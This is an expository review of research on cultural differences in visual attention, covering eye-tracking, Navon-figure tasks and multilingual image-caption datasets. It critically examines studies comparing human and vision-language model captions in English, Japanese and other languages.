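*Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders* (Šašinková, Čeněk and colleagues, 2023) used three-dimensional scenes in a virtual-reality headset instead of photographs. The participants were 242 students from Czechia, Ghana, Taiwan, and eastern and western Turkey. They viewed 28 scenes for four seconds each, and every scene had two focal objects, such as a scooter and a red car.

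| Group | Average time on the focal objects |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 688 ms |
| Ghana | 1,217 ms |
| Eastern Turkey | 1,327 ms |
| Czechia | 1,547 ms |
| Western Turkey | 1,761 ms |

The gap between Taiwanese and Czech students was very large, at 2.21 standard deviations. When viewing the photographs, students from the same two countries had spent almost exactly the same time on the focal objects. Because the difference depends so much on the pictures and medium, a single number for it would be misleading.

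The two Turkish groups differed by 0.89 standard deviations, about as much as Czechs and Taiwanese had differed in how long they looked at the background of one-object photographs. Šašinková and colleagues correctly expected more holistic attention in eastern Turkey, but they also expected the Czechs to be the most analytic group, and the western Turkish group was more analytic. They did not preregister the study. The share of women ranged from 26% in western Turkey to 69% in Taiwan, and women looked less at the focal objects. The ranking of the countries stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for gender, age, family size, wealth and other background variables.

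Čeněk summarises a similar study with photographs and 408 people from seven cultural samples. Taiwanese viewers spent less time on focal objects than every other group, while the Ghanaian and Turkish groups had the most analytic pattern. The German and Czech groups differed from the Taiwanese on some measures but not all. *Culture Shapes How We Look* (Duan, Wang and Hong, 2016) compared Chinese and African students, and Šašinková and colleagues cite it as showing distinct differences in eye movements.

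The results for Ghana differ between the photograph and virtual-reality studies. Ghanaian students had one of the most analytic patterns with photographs, but in virtual reality they looked at the focal objects for less time than the Czechs did. In both studies, the Taiwanese spent less time on the focal objects than every other group, so the contrast is between Taiwanese viewers and the rest rather than between East and West. An explanation based on ancient Greece also does not easily account for the Ghanaian result with photographs. The evidence comes mostly from one network of researchers, who recruited their East Asian participants in Taiwan.

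Results for pictures of people are also mixed. Lee and colleagues had 22 Taiwanese and 19 American students judge the emotion of a cartoon figure with two others on each side. The Taiwanese students first looked away from the central face after 1.55 seconds, compared with 2.44 for the Americans, and their fixations covered a wider area. The Americans spent a larger share of the time on the central face, but the difference in time on the surrounding faces was not significant in the stricter statistical tests.

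With a single face, some studies report the reverse pattern. Goh and colleagues cite work in which Westerners moved between the eyes, nose and mouth, while East Asians kept to the centre or the eyes. *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants* (2023) also found that Chinese participants fixated less often on the features, but they looked around the face instead of at its centre. These findings don't support a rule for all pictures that East Asians look more widely or that they look at the middle.

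### Simple figures in 11 countries

If holistic attention is a general habit, it should also appear when people look at plain shapes. A common test uses Navon figures, in which small digits or letters form a large one, such as a 4 made of many 8s. People with a more holistic style should be relatively quick to identify the large figure, while people with a more analytic style should be relatively quick to identify the small ones. A more analytic style should also help in an embedded-figures test, where people search for a simple shape hidden in a complex drawing.

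In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) gave three such tasks to 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. The researchers preregistered the design, recording their plans in advance so that they had less freedom to choose an analysis because they liked its result. According to Čeněk, students searched Navon-type figures in one task and matched them by similarity in another, and the third task used embedded figures. Some students took the tests in laboratories and others online.

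Raw response times are a poor basis for comparing countries. In the earlier study of Czech and Taiwanese students, Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka also gave participants a Navon task. The Taiwanese identified the large digit 0.17 seconds faster than the small ones, and the Czechs 0.13 seconds faster, a difference that was not significant. But the Taiwanese took about twice as long to identify digits of either size. As a share of the time for the small digits, the advantage was about 8% for the Taiwanese and 13% for the Czechs, so which country shows the larger advantage depends on whether it is measured in seconds or as a percentage.

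Lacko and colleagues therefore used two models of how people reach an answer. The first, the shifted Wald model, treats a decision as evidence that accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold. If $v$ is the average rate of accumulation, $a$ the threshold and $\theta$ the time for everything else, such as moving a hand, the average response time in the basic version is

$$E[T]=\theta+\frac{a}{v}.$$

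A person may answer slowly because they accumulate evidence slowly, set a high threshold for deciding, or move slowly. Each of these affects the spread of response times differently, so the model can estimate them separately. Lacko and colleagues used a version of the model with one more parameter.

Their second model, the linear ballistic accumulator, has a separate accumulator for each possible answer. Each starts at a random level $k$ and rises in a straight line at its own rate $d$. The first to reach the threshold $b$ determines the answer, after

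$$T=t_0+\frac{b-k}{d},$$

where $t_0$ again covers everything except the decision. This model uses errors as well as response times. In principle, both models can distinguish a person who processes large figures well from one who is simply careful, although Čeněk advises caution about how cleanly they do it.

The countries differed, but not along the expected line between East and West. Countries that the theory treats as holistic or analytic did not consistently show the corresponding pattern, and the order of the countries changed from task to task. *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (University of the Philippines, 2026), a summary by the researchers who ran the study, reports that the Filipino sample closely resembled the Slovak one.

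The researchers also tested whether a country's scores on Geert Hofstede's and Shalom Schwartz's scales, which rate national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and hierarchy, predicted its students' performance. Many of the scores did not predict performance. Individualism and long-term orientation were associated with both analytic and holistic performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that individualism makes people more analytic and less holistic.

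This is stronger evidence against a general East–West style than against a difference in how people look at scenes. The tasks used simple figures with no background scenery, and someone could look often at the rocks behind a fish and still be quick to find a small 8 inside a large 4. Taiwan was also the only East Asian country in the study, and the United States was not included.

People who attend to context may not favour a figure's overall shape. Oishi, Jaswal and colleagues (2014) note in *Cultural Variations in Global Versus Local Processing* that an interest in the background can also be an interest in detail. They showed people a figure, such as a square made of triangles, and asked whether it looked more like a figure with the same overall shape or one with the same small parts. In a sample of 1,843 adults aged 20 to 69, Americans chose the overall shape in an average of 6.35 of eight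 trials and Japanese in 5.61, which makes the Japanese less holistic by the usual reading of the test.

That gap was 0.31 standard deviations. Among students in the same paper, it was 1.44, although the Japanese students answered on paper and the Americans on a computer. Results from students may therefore exaggerate national differences, and nearly all the eye-tracking evidence comes from students. Other studies using Navon figures found the opposite, including an experiment cited by Oishi and colleagues in which 25 East Asians favoured the large figure more than 22 white Australians did.

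### Agreement between measures

If people had one general style, those who scored as holistic on one test should tend to do so on the others. Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka checked this in 108 students who had completed the Navon task and viewed the photographs. The size of a student's advantage on the large digits did not predict how they divided their gaze between object and background. Nationality did predict gaze, but all the variables together explained only 7 to 9% of the differences in gaze between students.

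In *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, a preregistered study published in 2023, Lacko, Prosek and colleagues compared six measures of cognitive style in 392 Czech participants. The measures included questionnaires, Navon-type and embedded figures, and a task based on the rod-and-frame test, in which people judge whether a rod is vertical while ignoring a tilted frame. They concluded that the measures reflect independent tendencies. Since all the participants came from one country, differences between cultures can't explain the lack of agreement between the measures.

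Unreliable tests might, however. If two tests have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

Lacko and colleagues examined reliability because earlier tests of cognitive style had serious problems with it. Noise could hide a moderate correlation between the measures. If two measures each had a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .6 would appear as .3. But the possibility of a hidden correlation doesn't justify using one measure as a substitute for another.

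The 11-country data led to a similar conclusion. When Lacko and colleagues sorted the students into groups with similar profiles, no group was strong on one style and weak on the other. A student could do well or poorly on both kinds of task, which would not happen if the styles were opposite ends of one scale. Čeněk concludes that cultural differences in looking at objects and backgrounds are real but depend on the task and measure, and that "holistic" covers several partly independent processes. He did find one link, in a study of 103 Czech and Chinese-speaking participants, where people who favoured the small figures in a Navon-type task also sorted map symbols more analytically.

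Social values do not connect the measures either. In the comparison of how Canadian and Chinese viewers look at faces, social orientation (roughly, how far people see themselves as independent or as part of a group) did not account for the difference in gaze. *Global and Local Processing Differences Within Ensemble Perception*, a conference poster by Lo, Tseng and Won (2026), reports a study in which people judged the sizes of circles in a display. Contrary to the prediction, those with more collectivist values tended to do worse on the global version of the task and better on the local one. The abstract describes this only as a trend and gives no effect sizes.

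### A human baseline for testing models

Researchers who ask whether a model resembles people from a particular culture need a human difference to compare it with. For gaze, the best-supported difference is that Taiwanese students spend more time than Czech students on the background of a photograph with a conspicuous object. It amounts to about a quarter of a second in four seconds of viewing with one object, and 0.3 seconds with two. Assuming that viewing times follow a normal curve, the chance that a random Taiwanese student looks at the background for longer than a random Czech student is

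$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.90}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.74,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about one pair in four, then, the Czech student looks at the background for longer. With the virtual-reality scenes, the corresponding chance that the Czech student looks longer at the focal objects is about 94%.

The evidence on gaze is too mixed to give a precise figure for the difference between Americans and Chinese. Their gaze differed clearly in one small experiment but not in a close replication, so the true difference could be anything from zero to fairly large. Researchers who compare an American model with a Chinese one shouldn't assume that the humans differ by a known amount.

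Captions should be compared with human descriptions rather than eye movements. The closest baseline comes from Senzaki and colleagues' fish scenes, where the share of first sentences that mentioned a focal fish was 23 percentage points higher among Canadians than among Japanese students. Part of that difference may come from the two languages, and Tajima and Duffield's results for Chinese speakers are a reason not to apply the figure to Mandarin.

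Czech and Taiwanese students were both faster at identifying the large digit than the small ones, and Japanese adults favoured the overall shape less than Americans did. Simple figures therefore offer no usable baseline for comparing East Asian and Western viewers. If a model identifies the large 4 before the small 8s, that is not evidence that it sees like an East Asian viewer.

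## What speakers of different languages mention in the same photograph

In the psychologists' studies, a few dozen students at a time described the fish scenes. Computer scientists have collected far more descriptions to train and test captioning models, and some of their collections contain captions of the same photographs in several languages. Across these captions, the image stays the same while the writer's language and culture vary together. However, these collections weren't built to study culture, and the instructions the writers followed affect what researchers can learn from the captions.

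### Three caption collections

COCO ("Common Objects in Context") is a Microsoft collection of photographs with about five English captions each. *STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017) describes a Japanese counterpart. In about half a year, some 2,100 part-time and crowdsourced workers wrote 820,310 Japanese captions, five for each of COCO's 164,062 images. They worked without the English captions, so these are native speakers' own descriptions rather than translations. With so many writers, one person's habits have little influence on the averages.

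The third collection, *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022), covers more languages with fewer pictures. It contains 100 photographs selected for each of 36 languages, taken where possible in a place where people speak that language. Professional annotators described all 3,600 photographs in every language, usually with two captions per language, for a total of 261,375 captions.

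One of the photographs shows a row of old racing cars in the Porsche museum in Stuttgart. A Spanish caption mentions the number 42 on one car, and a Thai caption mentions that the cars are convertibles. Neither English caption includes these details. One of the Japanese captions follows the usual Japanese word order and starts with the museum, while a natural English translation would start with the convertibles.

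The two main studies of these captions translated them into English and then counted what they mention. The results therefore show what people include in a description, but not whether they mention the background first.

### Measuring what people mention

Berger and Ponti compared 31 of the 36 languages in Crossmodal-3600. They left out Bengali, Maori, Cusco Quechua, Swahili and Telugu because native speakers rate Google's translations of these languages poorly. They translated the other captions with Google's software, extracted the nouns and looked them up in WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a tree, so that a squirrel is also a rodent, a mammal and an animal. When a word such as "bank" had several meanings, a language model chose the one that best fitted the caption.

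The top of Berger and Ponti's tree has 25 broad categories, including animals, buildings, clothing and sky. They also looked at every photograph and recorded which of the 25 were visible. This removed false mentions, such as the camera in "a woman standing with her back to the camera". In a sample of 155 captions, their program found 240 of the 247 things mentioned and gave 7 wrong answers.

They then calculated entity saliency, the share of an image's captions in one language that mention a given kind of thing visible in it. For language $l$, entity $o$ and image $i$,

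$$\text{saliency}(l,o,i)=\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l} f(o,c_j),$$

where $n_l$ is the number of captions of that image in the language, and $f(o,c_j)$ is 1 if caption $c_j$ mentions the entity and 0 if it doesn't.

In one example, a photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions mention dancers. Of the three Dutch captions, one mentions dancers, one mentions "two people in costume" and one mentions only the costume and the performance. The saliency of "dancer" is therefore 2/2 = 1 in Indonesian and 1/3 in Dutch. Because a dancer is also a person, the saliency of "person" is 1 in Indonesian and 2/3 in Dutch.

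With two captions, the score for a single photograph can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Berger and Ponti therefore averaged each category's scores over all the photographs in which it was visible.

### What every language mentions and what varies

Speakers of all the languages often mention animals, food and people. Averaged over the languages, saliency was 0.693 for animals, 0.669 for food and 0.660 for people, so about two captions in three mention them when they are visible. Saliency was lowest for bags (0.109), watches and clocks (0.093) and jewellery (0.070). Despite any cultural differences, speakers share a strong tendency to name living things and food and leave out accessories. This resembles the eye-tracking results, in which both groups usually looked longer at the focal object than at the background.

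The categories that varied most between languages were sky, plants and mountains, with standard deviations of 0.109, 0.069 and 0.063. A language's figure for sky typically differed from the average by about 11 percentage points. Berger and Ponti consider this variation consistent with the psychologists' findings, since all three are usually in the background.

That is reasonable, but a standard deviation doesn't show which languages mention the sky more. It would be just as large if Danish writers mentioned the sky most and Japanese writers least. Some of the variation may also come from individual annotators. Berger and Ponti warn that only two annotators worked in each language, while Thapliyal and colleagues specify two different annotators for each image, which would allow for a larger pool. If the pool was small, one annotator who often mentioned the sky could noticeably change a language's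 average.

Berger and Ponti also tested whether neighbouring or related languages resemble each other. They calculated how far apart two languages, $l$ and $k$, are in their saliency scores $s$ over all entities and images:

$$d(l,k)=\sqrt{\sum_o\sum_i\left(s_{l,o,i}-s_{k,o,i}\right)^2}.$$

This distance had weak but statistically significant correlations with geographic distance (r = .34) and with distance in the language family tree (r = .26), so the differences are probably not just the habits of individual writers. A comparison based on linguistic features found no correlation (r = −.01), but the features were inventories of speech sounds, so it doesn't test Tajima and Duffield's suggestion that word order trains people to attend to surroundings.

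### Photographs from Japan

In all 31 languages, writers mentioned more entities in photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than in those from English-speaking areas. This fits the hypothesis of Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda that Japanese surroundings contain more to notice.

However, the captions in all 31 languages describe the same two sets of about 100 photographs each, so the languages are not independent tests. If the Japanese set contained more people or meals, its captions would mention more entities in every language. The sets can also be repetitive. Berger and Ponti noticed that 17 of the 100 photographs from Ukrainian-speaking areas show the same large protest. Unlike Miyamoto and colleagues, Thapliyal and colleagues didn't match the places. They selected from the available photographs with location data, some of which tourists may have taken.

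Familiarity seems to matter less. Writers in most languages mentioned about as many entities in photographs from their own region as in those from elsewhere. Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai writers mentioned more in photographs from their own region, which Berger and Ponti interpret as a possible regional effect. At least the Japanese result has a simpler explanation, because writers in every language mentioned more in the photographs from Japan.

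### English and Japanese captions

Berger and Ponti used COCO and STAIR to compare two languages directly. They calculated each category's average saliency in both languages and divided one by the other. The table lists the five largest ratios in each direction. All are statistically significant except the one for musical instruments.

| Mentioned more in English | English ÷ Japanese | Mentioned more in Japanese | Japanese ÷ English |
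|---|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

Japanese writers mentioned mountains more often than English writers did, but buildings, furniture and water less often. If the difference were only that Japanese writers gave more attention to the background, they should have mentioned all four more often. Clothing and body parts also fit this explanation badly, because they are usually details of a focal person, which analytic attention should favour. The sky, which varied most across the 31 languages, is in neither list, so Japanese writers mentioned it at most 1.18 times as often as English writers.

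The results don't refute the claim either, because an object's category doesn't establish whether it is focal or in the background. A building can be the subject of a photograph or stand behind a cyclist, and furniture is the main subject in many of COCO's photographs of kitchens and living rooms. A proper test would require marking which things are focal in each photograph, as Masuda and Nisbett did for the fish. Ratios can also make rare mentions look important. A rise from 2% to 4% of captions gives the same ratio as a rise from 30% to 60%, and Berger and Ponti note that the largest differences are among things seldom mentioned in any language.

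The result for clothing is the most robust. In Crossmodal-3600, the ratio was even higher, at 3.78, and the ratio for body parts was 3.52. Among individual garments, Berger and Ponti found that only shirts were significantly more salient in Japanese in both collections. They suggest a cultural motive, but a convention of Japanese description, such as identifying people by what they are wearing, could produce the same captions.

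### How the instructions shape the captions

COCO and STAIR also had different rules for captions. COCO's instructions, which Berger and Ponti reprint, required writers to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details and avoid beginning with "There is". STAIR required a single sentence of more than 15 characters, in a plain written style, that described only visible things and gave no opinions, but it had no rule against unimportant details.

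A shirt is an obvious example of an unimportant detail, so the different rules could explain why Japanese writers mention clothing more. Crossmodal-3600 makes this less likely, because its writers had the same instructions in every language and the gap in mentions of clothing was larger there. The rules also can't easily explain why English writers mention buildings and furniture more.

COCO's ban on "There is" affects how captions open. An English writer who wants to start with the setting can't write "There is a beach with a motorcycle on it" and has to write something like "On a beach, a motorcycle...". The rule also excludes "There is a motorcycle on the beach", so its overall effect on whether the setting or the object comes first is uncertain. Even so, differences between the first words of COCO and STAIR captions may reflect the datasets' different rules as well as their different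 languages.

Thapliyal and colleagues gave Crossmodal-3600's writers a procedure with six steps:

1. Identify the most salient objects or people.
2. Identify the main relation between them.
3. Identify the main activity.
4. Identify their most salient attributes.
5. Identify the background or setting.
6. Put everything together.

The example is a picture of a girl in front of a whiteboard, with the suggested captions "a smiling girl standing in a classroom" and "a young girl smiling in a classroom". Under this procedure, the writer looks for the focal object first and the setting almost last, and both captions follow that order. The procedure can influence what a writer selects, but Japanese grammar would still normally put the classroom before the girl.

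The annotators' preparation also encouraged a common style. Before writing their own captions, they rated 15 English captions from a model trained on COCO-style captions. Thapliyal and colleagues wanted the annotators to absorb that style without translating the English captions, so they hid those captions before asking for new ones. All the annotators had to read English well, and the guidelines were in English.

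These precautions make sense for a benchmark, which needs comparable captions, but in a study of culture they probably make the languages look more alike than they are in everyday description. The variation in mentions of sky and mountains is more impressive because it appeared even though everyone had learned to name the focal object first. For the same reason, finding no difference in these captions would be weak evidence that none exists.

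### Do several languages together cover more?

In *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) examined whether captions in different languages together describe an image more fully than captions in a single language. They studied captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They published a later version of the paper at CVPR 2025, a leading computer-vision conference.

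The study used human captions from Crossmodal-3600 and also had two systems describe the same photographs: LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and Vertex, Google's commercial service for developers. LLaVA learned to describe images mainly from English data, and its ability in other languages comes from its base language model. Its Japanese and Korean captions were so poor that the researchers dropped them.

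GPT-4 translated all the captions into English, and another model turned each into a scene graph, a list of the objects in a caption with their attributes and relations. "A red motorcycle near a beach" contains two objects, the attribute "red" and the relation "near". The researchers combined the graphs of three captions and merged words for the same thing, such as "man" and "person". If a second caption adds a palm tree to the motorcycle and beach, and a third adds nothing, the combined graph has three objects.

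| Source of captions | Objects, one language | Objects, mixed languages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Crossmodal-3600) | 2.98 | 4.35 | 46.0% |
| LLaVA | 4.78 | 5.93 | 24.1% |
| Vertex | 3.48 | 4.17 | 19.8% |

The average gain for the two systems is 21.9%. The 46.0% gain for people compares the average over all mixed sets with the average over all single-language sets, so the gain for a particular combination may differ. English, French and Chinese captions together mentioned 3.71 objects, 43.2% more than the English set, but English is a low baseline because its captions mention the fewest objects of the seven languages. The gain is 31% over the average of the separate English, French and Chinese sets, which is 2.83 objects.

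The figure for human captions has a more serious problem. The single-language sets were supposed to combine three captions, but Crossmodal-3600 has exactly two English captions for every photograph. No photograph has three Russian or three Japanese captions, and fewer than 1% have three Chinese ones. Mixed-language sets can easily contain three different captions, so for several languages the comparison can't have been between equal numbers of different human captions.

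A third caption adds objects even if language makes no difference. If every writer independently mentions an object with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $n$ captions mentions it is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

If each caption has a probability $s$ = 0.3 of mentioning an object, the chance that at least one caption mentions it is 51% for two captions and 66% for three, a relative gain of 29%. For something prominent, such as a person with $s$ = 0.66, the gain is only about 9%. An unequal number of captions could account for a good part of the 46.0%, though the exact share depends on how often people mention each object.

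The comparison for the two models does not have this problem. Ye and colleagues generated 75,600 Vertex captions for 3,600 photographs in seven languages, and 54,000 LLaVA captions in five, which is exactly three captions per photograph in each language for both models. The 21.9% figure is therefore more reliable, and the table is not good evidence that people vary twice as much as models.

The supplement to the conference version, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2025), reports a much smaller gain from a separate human study. Ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan described 30 photographs. Combining English with Japanese captions gave 8.4% more objects than combining English captions with each other. The study is small and covers only two languages, but it avoids the shortage of captions in Crossmodal-3600.

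### Objects that are really there, and other English models

Ye and colleagues checked whether mixed captions contain more objects simply because models make more mistakes in some languages. They counted only objects that matched the labels in Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled many of the objects in each photograph. Vertex captions in English, French and Chinese together included 23.9% more labelled objects than three English captions, so at least part of the extra content is correct. Even the mixed captions covered only about 12% of the labelled objects, so two good descriptions of the same photograph could mention very different objects.

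Another test compared changing the language with changing the model. The researchers combined three captions that one system had written in different languages, then compared them with three English captions, one from the same system and one each from GIT and BLIP, two older captioning models. For Vertex, the multilingual captions mentioned 92.4% as many objects as the English captions from different models. For LLaVA, the published counts give about 89%.

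Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that language is important, since models with different training data should differ a great deal. But asking three models in English produces a slightly fuller description than asking one model in three languages, so greater variety is not necessarily a sign of culture.

The paper also reports that 47.8% of the objects in Vertex captions across languages are missing from the captions of the English models GIT and BLIP, and that Asian languages have more such objects than European ones. The published counts don't support either statement as worded. Vertex and the English models share 1.87 objects on average, and the English models mention 3.59. The 47.8% is therefore approximately the share of the English models' objects that Vertex leaves out (1 − 1.87/3.59).

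The comparison between Asian and European languages has a similar problem. Vertex's Japanese captions share fewer objects with the English models' captions than its English captions do (1.73 against 1.96), but they also contain fewer objects overall. About 45% of the objects in Vertex's Japanese captions are missing from the English models' captions, compared with 46% of those in its English captions.

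### Fine-tuning on one language at a time

If captions in each language have a consistent character, a model should be able to learn it. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the model GIT on English translations of captions for 1,800 photographs. They trained one version for each language and one on an equal mixture of all seven, then tested every version on another 1,800 photographs. The SPICE score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the objects, attributes and relations in a model's caption match those in the reference captions. The table gives part of the results for human captions.

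| Fine-tuned on | Tested on English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.254** | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| French | 0.182 | **0.181** | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.150 |
| Chinese | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.142 |
| Japanese | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.124 | **0.154** | 0.144 |
| Korean | 0.151 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.134 | **0.159** |
| All seven | 0.179 | 0.153 | **0.131** | 0.149 | 0.151 |

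In six of the seven languages, the best model was the one fine-tuned on that language. On Chinese captions, the model fine-tuned on a mixture of languages did best, and the French version also beat the Chinese one. The advantage was largest for English, but some of it may come from wording, because the English captions were the only ones GPT-4 didn't translate. Most of the other advantages were small. On Japanese captions, for example, the Japanese version scored 0.154 and the mixture 0.149.

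With Vertex captions, the model fine-tuned on the same language as the test captions did best in all seven cases. The supplement has a separate table for LLaVA, but all 36 of its scores match those in the Vertex table to two decimal places, so it is doubtful that they are an independent result.

The models clearly learned something specific to each set of captions. It could be a preference for certain objects, a level of detail or the habits of a few annotators. The pattern doesn't look like a division between East and West, because the French model did better on Japanese captions than the Korean or Chinese model.

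### Variety without a direction

A larger combined graph shows that the captions differ, but not how they differ. If English captions of the motorcycle photograph mention its headlight and Japanese captions mention its saddle, combining them increases the number of objects even though none of the captions mention the beach. The increase would also be the same if the English captions described the background and the Japanese ones did not. The hypothesis of holistic attention predicts that captions in particular languages mention more of the background, so testing it requires sorting the objects into focal and background objects and comparing individual languages.

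The separate totals for each language don't settle the matter, but they show how unstable any apparent direction is.

| Language | Objects, people | Attributes, people | Objects, Vertex | Attributes, Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.59 | 1.27 | 3.65 | 1.67 |
| French | 2.92 | 1.66 | 3.51 | 1.67 |
| German | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.60 | 1.79 |
| Russian | 3.03 | 1.74 | 3.86 | 1.86 |
| Chinese | 2.99 | 2.01 | 3.46 | 1.66 |
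| Japanese | 3.41 | 2.47 | 3.13 | 1.59 |
| Korean | 2.71 | 1.46 | 3.18 | 1.62 |

Among people, Japanese writers mentioned the most objects and English writers the fewest. These results only partly fit the distinction between holistic and analytic attention. Korean writers mentioned nearly as few objects as English writers, and Japanese writers also mentioned almost twice as many attributes as English writers, although the theory associates properties of objects with analytic attention. Some of the extra objects that Japanese writers mentioned may be the shirts that Berger and Ponti found. In Vertex captions the order is reversed, and the Japanese captions mention the fewest objects of all seven languages.

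To check the translations, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a caption's original language from a numerical summary of its English translation. It was right 16.43% of the time, compared with 14.29% for random guessing, and they concluded that translation left few traces in the text. But the classifier could also have used any regular tendency for writers in one language to describe more of the setting. Its near-chance accuracy suggests that any such tendency is weak or that the summaries don't capture it well.

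The only evidence in this work about which group mentions the background more comes from the 30 photographs that American and Japanese speakers described. In the sample captions for a picture of model boats, English speakers mentioned small boats on a river, and Japanese speakers added a building or a town behind them. For another picture, English speakers wrote about luggage beside some tables, and Japanese speakers also mentioned a man sitting in the room. Ye and colleagues concluded from reading the captions that Japanese speakers mention the background more. They chose which examples to publish and did not count background mentions, so readers can't tell how large or consistent the difference was.

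## Japanese and English captions from the same models

Sabir and colleagues measured whether the object or the background comes first in thousands of model captions. These include English and Japanese captions generated by the same model for the same photographs, so only the prompt language differs.

### Choosing photographs and sorting captions

The researchers drew 7,000 photographs at random from COCO, the collection with English captions, and kept 5,000 in which software could clearly identify an object. Four object detectors labelled each photograph, and the researchers scored how similar the labels were for each of the six pairs of detectors. They kept a photograph if at least three scores exceeded 0.8, which would happen if three detectors agreed on "motorcycle", for example.

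This filter favours photographs with an obvious focal object and lowers the share of captions that open with the background. For 1,000 filtered photographs, 20.80% of GPT-4o's English captions and 26.10% of its Japanese captions opened with the background, compared with 26.20% and 35.50% for 1,000 unfiltered photographs.

GPT-4o and two sizes of Gemma 3 wrote captions in English. GPT-4o, the larger Gemma 3 and VILA-JP, a model built in Japan, wrote them in Japanese. GPT-4o was also the model judge, and it labelled background-first captions "holistic". One version of its instructions had five labelled examples chosen at random, and the other had three holistic and three analytic examples. The figures below are the shares of captions it labelled "holistic".

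### Results for 5,000 photographs

| Captions | Random examples | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| People, English | 10.70% | 13.10% |
| GPT-4o, English | 19.22% | 19.80% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 23.64% | 28.64% |
| Gemma-3-27B, English | 14.50% | 13.54% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Japanese | 13.50% | 21.14% |
| VILA-JP, Japanese | 13.88% | 16.90% |

With balanced examples, the Japanese share is 8.84 percentage points higher than the English share for GPT-4o and 7.60 points higher for Gemma. With this many captions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. Still, more than 70% of the captions in each language open with the object, so the motorcycle example is not typical of GPT-4o's Japanese captions.

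Whether Gemma shows a clear difference between the languages depends on which five or six example captions the judge was given. With the random set, its Japanese captions score 1 point lower than its English ones, which could easily be chance. Changing the examples moved the Japanese shares of the three models by 3.0 to 7.6 points, but the English shares of GPT-4o and Gemma by less than 1 point. The judge's threshold seems much less certain for Japanese captions.

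The paper's main table puts results for English captions from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma beside results for Japanese captions from the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger version's English results are in the appendix, so readers can also miss the comparison between the two languages in the same model.

### Translating people's captions

To test how much of a gap like this comes from the language itself, Sabir and colleagues took captions written by people and translated the English ones into Japanese and the Japanese ones into English, using GPT-4o and Google Translate. They then had the judge score the translations.

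The Japanese captions come from a set of 131,740 captions for 26,500 COCO photographs, which Miyazaki and Shimizu collected for *Cross-Lingual Image Caption Generation* (2016). Workers on Yahoo Japan's crowdsourcing service wrote the captions in Japanese while looking at the photographs. Sabir and colleagues mistakenly call them professional translations of the English captions, which makes the control sound weaker than it is. Translations would have the same content as the English captions, so the control could not reveal differences in what Japanese and English writers choose to say.

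| Who wrote the captions | Scored in English | Scored in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English writers | 12.34% (original) | 27.54% (translated) |
| Japanese writers | 16.26% (translated) | 27.48% (original) |

The two sets of originals differ by 15.14 points (27.48 − 12.34). The table allows this gap to be split into a part associated with the language and a part associated with the writers.

To find the language part, keep the writers the same and change the language. The share rises by 27.54 − 12.34 = 15.20 points for the English writers and by 27.48 − 16.26 = 11.22 points for the Japanese writers. The average is

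$$\frac{15.20+11.22}{2}=13.21.$$

To find the content part, keep the language the same and change the writers. In English, the captions of the Japanese writers score 16.26 − 12.34 = 3.92 points higher. In Japanese, they score 27.48 − 27.54 = −0.06 points higher, which is no difference at all. The average is

$$\frac{3.92-0.06}{2}=1.93.$$

The two parts, 13.21 and 1.93, add up to the whole gap of 15.14. About 87% of the gap is associated with the language the judge reads the caption in, and about 13% with the people who wrote the caption.

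Translation software raised the share of English captions that mentioned the background first from 12% to 28%, the level of captions by native Japanese writers, even though it had no access to the photographs. This share is a poor measure of attention because it can change this much without anyone looking at the picture again.

Even the 1.93 points may overstate how much of the difference comes from the writers. Translations often keep traces of the original word order, so Japanese captions translated into English may open with the setting more often than captions written in English. English captions that Sabir and colleagues translated into Japanese and back scored 15.20%, nearly 3 points above the originals, although their content should be the same. The Japanese writers' captions scored 16.26% in English translation, only 1.06 points above the back-translated English ones. In Japanese,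 where both sets had been translated from English, the Japanese writers' captions scored lower, at 26.58% against 27.54% for the English writers' captions. Averaged over the two comparisons, the Japanese writers' captions scored 0.05 points higher.

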